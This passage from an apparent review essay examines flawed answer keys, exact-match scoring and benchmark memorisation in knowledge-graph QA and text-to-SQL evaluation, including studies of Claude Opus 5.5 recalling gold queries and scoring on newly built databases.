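Knowledge graph benchmarks have similar problems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand and judged only 57% of the answers correct on average. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
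| KQA Pro | 60 | 66.7% |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.3% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% |

With 60 questions the margin of error is about 12 points, but no margin that size could rescue MetaQA or GrailQA.

Some of WebQSP's answers are wrong. For example, its answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005. Others are out of date, such as the one that lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Some questions have no definite answer, including "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?"

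These errors don't all affect the gap in the same way. Zhang and colleagues check the answers against the real world, but the benchmarks test what a particular graph contains. A program that looks up Peru's president in an old copy of Freebase will return Humala and score a point, whoever trained it. A model that answers from memory is at a disadvantage because the expected answer is outdated. MetaQA is the extreme case. The fine-tuned UniKGQA scored 99.1 on its 3-hop questions, which would be impossible if the answer key did not follow the graph consistently, however poorly the graph describes the world.

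The answer 2005 is different because no sensible reading of the question leads to it, so only a model that imitates the annotators' odd choices of relation is likely to produce it. WebQSP seems to have many such choices. Adding three similar solved questions to the prompt raised GRASP's WebQSP score by 25 points, which is hard to explain unless the examples taught GPT-4.1 mini how the annotators had mapped questions to Freebase. Part of the 18.5-point gap between GRASP and the best fine-tuned system on WebQSP therefore probably exists because the fine-tuned system learned the annotators' choices in training.

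Marking by exact wording adds to the problem. WebQSP's answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" fails. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a new benchmark of their own, KGQAGen-10k. For each of its 10,787 questions, a language model wrote the question and a SPARQL query from a small piece of Wikidata, and a program kept the question only if the query returned the intended answer. By their own check of 300 questions, 96% of the answers are correct. They scored each model twice, once by exact match and once with GPT-4o-mini deciding whether a response that failed the exact match meant the same thing:

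| Model | Exact match | With a check of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no graph | 47.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o, no graph | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o, searching the graph (Plan-on-Graph) | 50.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o, given the right triples | 82.5 | 84.9 |

Under strict marking, GPT-4o lost 9 points when it answered from memory but only 2 when the prompt contained the right triples, presumably because it could then copy the names that the answer key uses. A fine-tuned model learns those names from its training questions.

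An answer key can also be incomplete because the benchmark's creators trimmed the graph. In *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested the 7,105 questions of the PathQuestion benchmark on the larger graph they came from. For 5,325 of them, the official path also led to answers that the key does not list, and both untuned and trained models scored lower.

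### Remembering Wikidata

On the memorisation side, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, tested whether models write queries over Wikidata from memory. They gave 11 open models the same questions with three kinds of prompt. For "Who developed Skype?", the prompts contained:

1. only the question and the name of the graph;
2. also the identifiers that the gold query uses, `Q40984` for Skype and `P178` for "developer";
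3. made-up identifiers instead, `kg:6211` and `kg:1548`, with no mention of Wikidata. A program changed them back before running the query.

The questions came from QALD-9-plus, whose predecessors researchers have used for more than a decade. The table shows the share of correct answers for the five best models:

| Model | Question only | Real identifiers | Made-up identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
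| Mistral-Large | 6 | 61 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 56 | 50 |
| Mistral-Small | 1 | 52 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 1 | 46 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 40 | 35 |

The disguise lowered these models' scores by 5 to 20 points. Some models wrote real Wikidata identifiers when the prompt contained only made-up ones, and the real ones can only have come from training. Gashkov and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised data.

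The models may not be remembering the test questions, though. Knowing that `P178` means "developer" also helps a model answer new questions about Wikidata. A model that had memorised QALD's gold queries would also have done well when given only the question, but none scored above 6% that way.

Gashkov and colleagues' second argument is a comparison with MCWQ, a rarely used benchmark over the same graph. The best score on it was 15% with real identifiers and 1% with made-up ones. Scores did not improve when GPT-4o reworded the clumsier questions, and Gashkov and colleagues infer that the models did badly because they had not seen the benchmark. But MCWQ's questions also combine more conditions than QALD's, and rewording does not remove those conditions, so MCWQ may be harder.

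### What Claude Opus 5.5 remembers

The older evidence of memorisation in text-to-SQL was also indirect. According to *SPENCE* (2026), Ranaldi and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 did much worse on Termite, a new and presumably unseen dataset, than on Spider. Termite might also have been harder.

Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) tested recall directly in *LuthorSQL*. They had built a small text-to-SQL model that passes difficult questions to Claude Opus 5.5, and wanted to know how far to trust Opus's benchmark scores. They gave Opus a question and the name of its database, with no schema or tools, and asked for the SQL.

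A model in that position should fail. For the Greek question from the first section, it would have to guess that the database has a table called `cities` with a column called `country`, and that `city_id` links it to `games`. Opus mostly succeeded:

| Test | Questions | Right result, no schema | Gold query word for word, no schema | Right result, with the database and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
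| Spider-Realistic | 508 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| KaggleDBQA | 185 | 79.5 | 53.0 | 76.2 |
| BIRD, held-out training questions | 348 | 79.3 | 48.3 | 80.2 |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 500 | 86.2 | 58.4 | |

The word-for-word comparison ignores spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. Opus's queries matched the gold queries even in how each dataset abbreviates table names. On the three tests scored both with and without database access, access changed Opus's accuracy by at most about 3 points and did not always raise it.

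Memon and colleagues also gave Opus the first half of 100 questions from each test and asked it to finish them. Opus completed 91 of the BIRD Mini-Dev questions word for word when the prompt named the dataset, and 25 when it did not.

Recall on this scale seems to be new. Beskorovainyi found that only 4.2% to 5.6% of the queries that untuned Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 models wrote for BIRD's development set matched the gold query exactly. Opus with tools matched it on 20.9% of the same questions. Opus is also right far more often, and correct queries are more likely to match the gold query by chance, but this probably doesn't explain a fourfold difference.

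With tools, Opus scored 84.0% on BIRD's original development set, 13.5 points above the tuned 32-billion-parameter Arctic model. Some of that lead could come from memorised answers. When Memon and colleagues rescored the same answers against BIRD's revised key, Opus's score fell from 84.0% to 77.3% and that of their own small model fell from 59.4% to 55.7%. Some drop was expected because both models had answered the old wording of the questions. On 83 questions whose gold result had changed, Opus, with the small model's suggestions in its prompt, matched the old answer 39 times and the new one 26 times. The small model matched the old answer 15 times and the new one 24 times. This is the pattern one would expect if Opus remembers the old key, although Memon and colleagues note that the difference is not significant with so few questions.

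Contamination is less of a problem when comparing one model before and after tuning than when comparing different models. When Snowflake and Databricks measured a 6-point gain from tuning Qwen2.5-Coder, the model had the same general training before and after, so whatever it had memorised of BIRD should have raised both scores about equally. A tuned open model and a newer commercial one may have memorised different amounts, which could bias a comparison between them.

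### Renamed columns and new databases

An agent that has memorised a benchmark may still be able to answer its questions without relying on that memory. Memon and colleagues tried two ways of removing the memory.

They first had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reword the questions and rename every table and column in eight BIRD databases, so that no new name shared a word with the old one. A program translated the gold queries and checked that they still returned the original results. Opus scored 72.9% on the 177 renamed questions and 72.3% on the originals, a difference of one question. Verbatim recall can't have helped with the renamed versions, because the old column names would have caused errors. Opus could still have remembered the structure of a query, such as which kinds of table to join. It also had the small model's candidate queries in its prompt, so the result doesn't measure Opus alone.

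For the other test, they built eight databases from public records dated July 2026 or later, after Opus's training data ends. The records cover earthquakes, food and drug recalls, English house prices and the knockout matches of the 2026 World Cup, among other subjects. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the questions, hints and gold queries. GLM 5.3 judged them, and 30 questions per database were kept. Language model agents then wrote their own query for each question before seeing the gold one, and rejected 13 of the 240 questions, leaving 227.

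The table compares Opus, which works alone and uses tools, with LuthorSQL, a small fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. LuthorSQL makes all the choices in a query at once, such as the output column and the filters, from fixed lists of options, instead of writing SQL word by word. A program converts up to 32 combinations of choices into SQL and runs them, and a second trained component picks one.

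| Test | Questions | LuthorSQL, tuned | Claude Opus 5.5, untuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, held-out training questions | 348 | 63.2 | 80.2 | −17.0 |
| KaggleDBQA and Spider-Realistic | 693 | 70.3 | 88.3 | −18.0 |
| BIRD, original development set | 1,534 | 59.4 | 84.0 | −24.6 |
| New databases | 227 | 63.9 | 97.4 | −33.5 |

Opus's lead grew on databases it had never seen, whereas a lead based mainly on memory should have shrunk. Memory did not produce the 97.4%, so the high text-to-SQL scores of the strongest untuned models reflect real ability, at least when they can explore the database.

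The size of the lead on the new databases is less reliable. Memon and colleagues concede that the questions are easier than BIRD's, because they often name the columns or codes to use. Language models did nearly all the checking, and an author examined only 20 questions by hand and found no errors. The checking may also have favoured Opus. Nobody recorded which model ran the agents that rejected 13 questions, and if it was a Claude model, the questions that confused it would probably have confused Opus too. Counting all 13 as failures lowers Opus's score to 92.1%. Several models agreed on the new test's answer key, whereas a wrong gold query in BIRD can cause a correct answer from Opus to be marked wrong. Some of the jump from about 80% to 97% probably comes from the cleaner key.

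LuthorSQL scored 3 points below OmniSQL-7B, the tuned model it is built on, and its fixed options can't express about 15% of the gold queries in BIRD's development set. It is faster, taking 0.84 seconds per question on one graphics card. OmniSQL had already been trained on all of BIRD's training databases, which gave LuthorSQL an advantage there that the table doesn't show, so contamination can inflate a tuned model's scores too.

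LuthorSQL's mistakes are fairly easy to predict. On 102 of the 227 questions about the new databases, its best answer scored well above the next one, and 96.1% of those answers were correct. When it passed only the remaining questions to Opus through Anthropic's programming interface, the two together scored 95.2% and cost a third less than Opus alone, which scored 95.6%.
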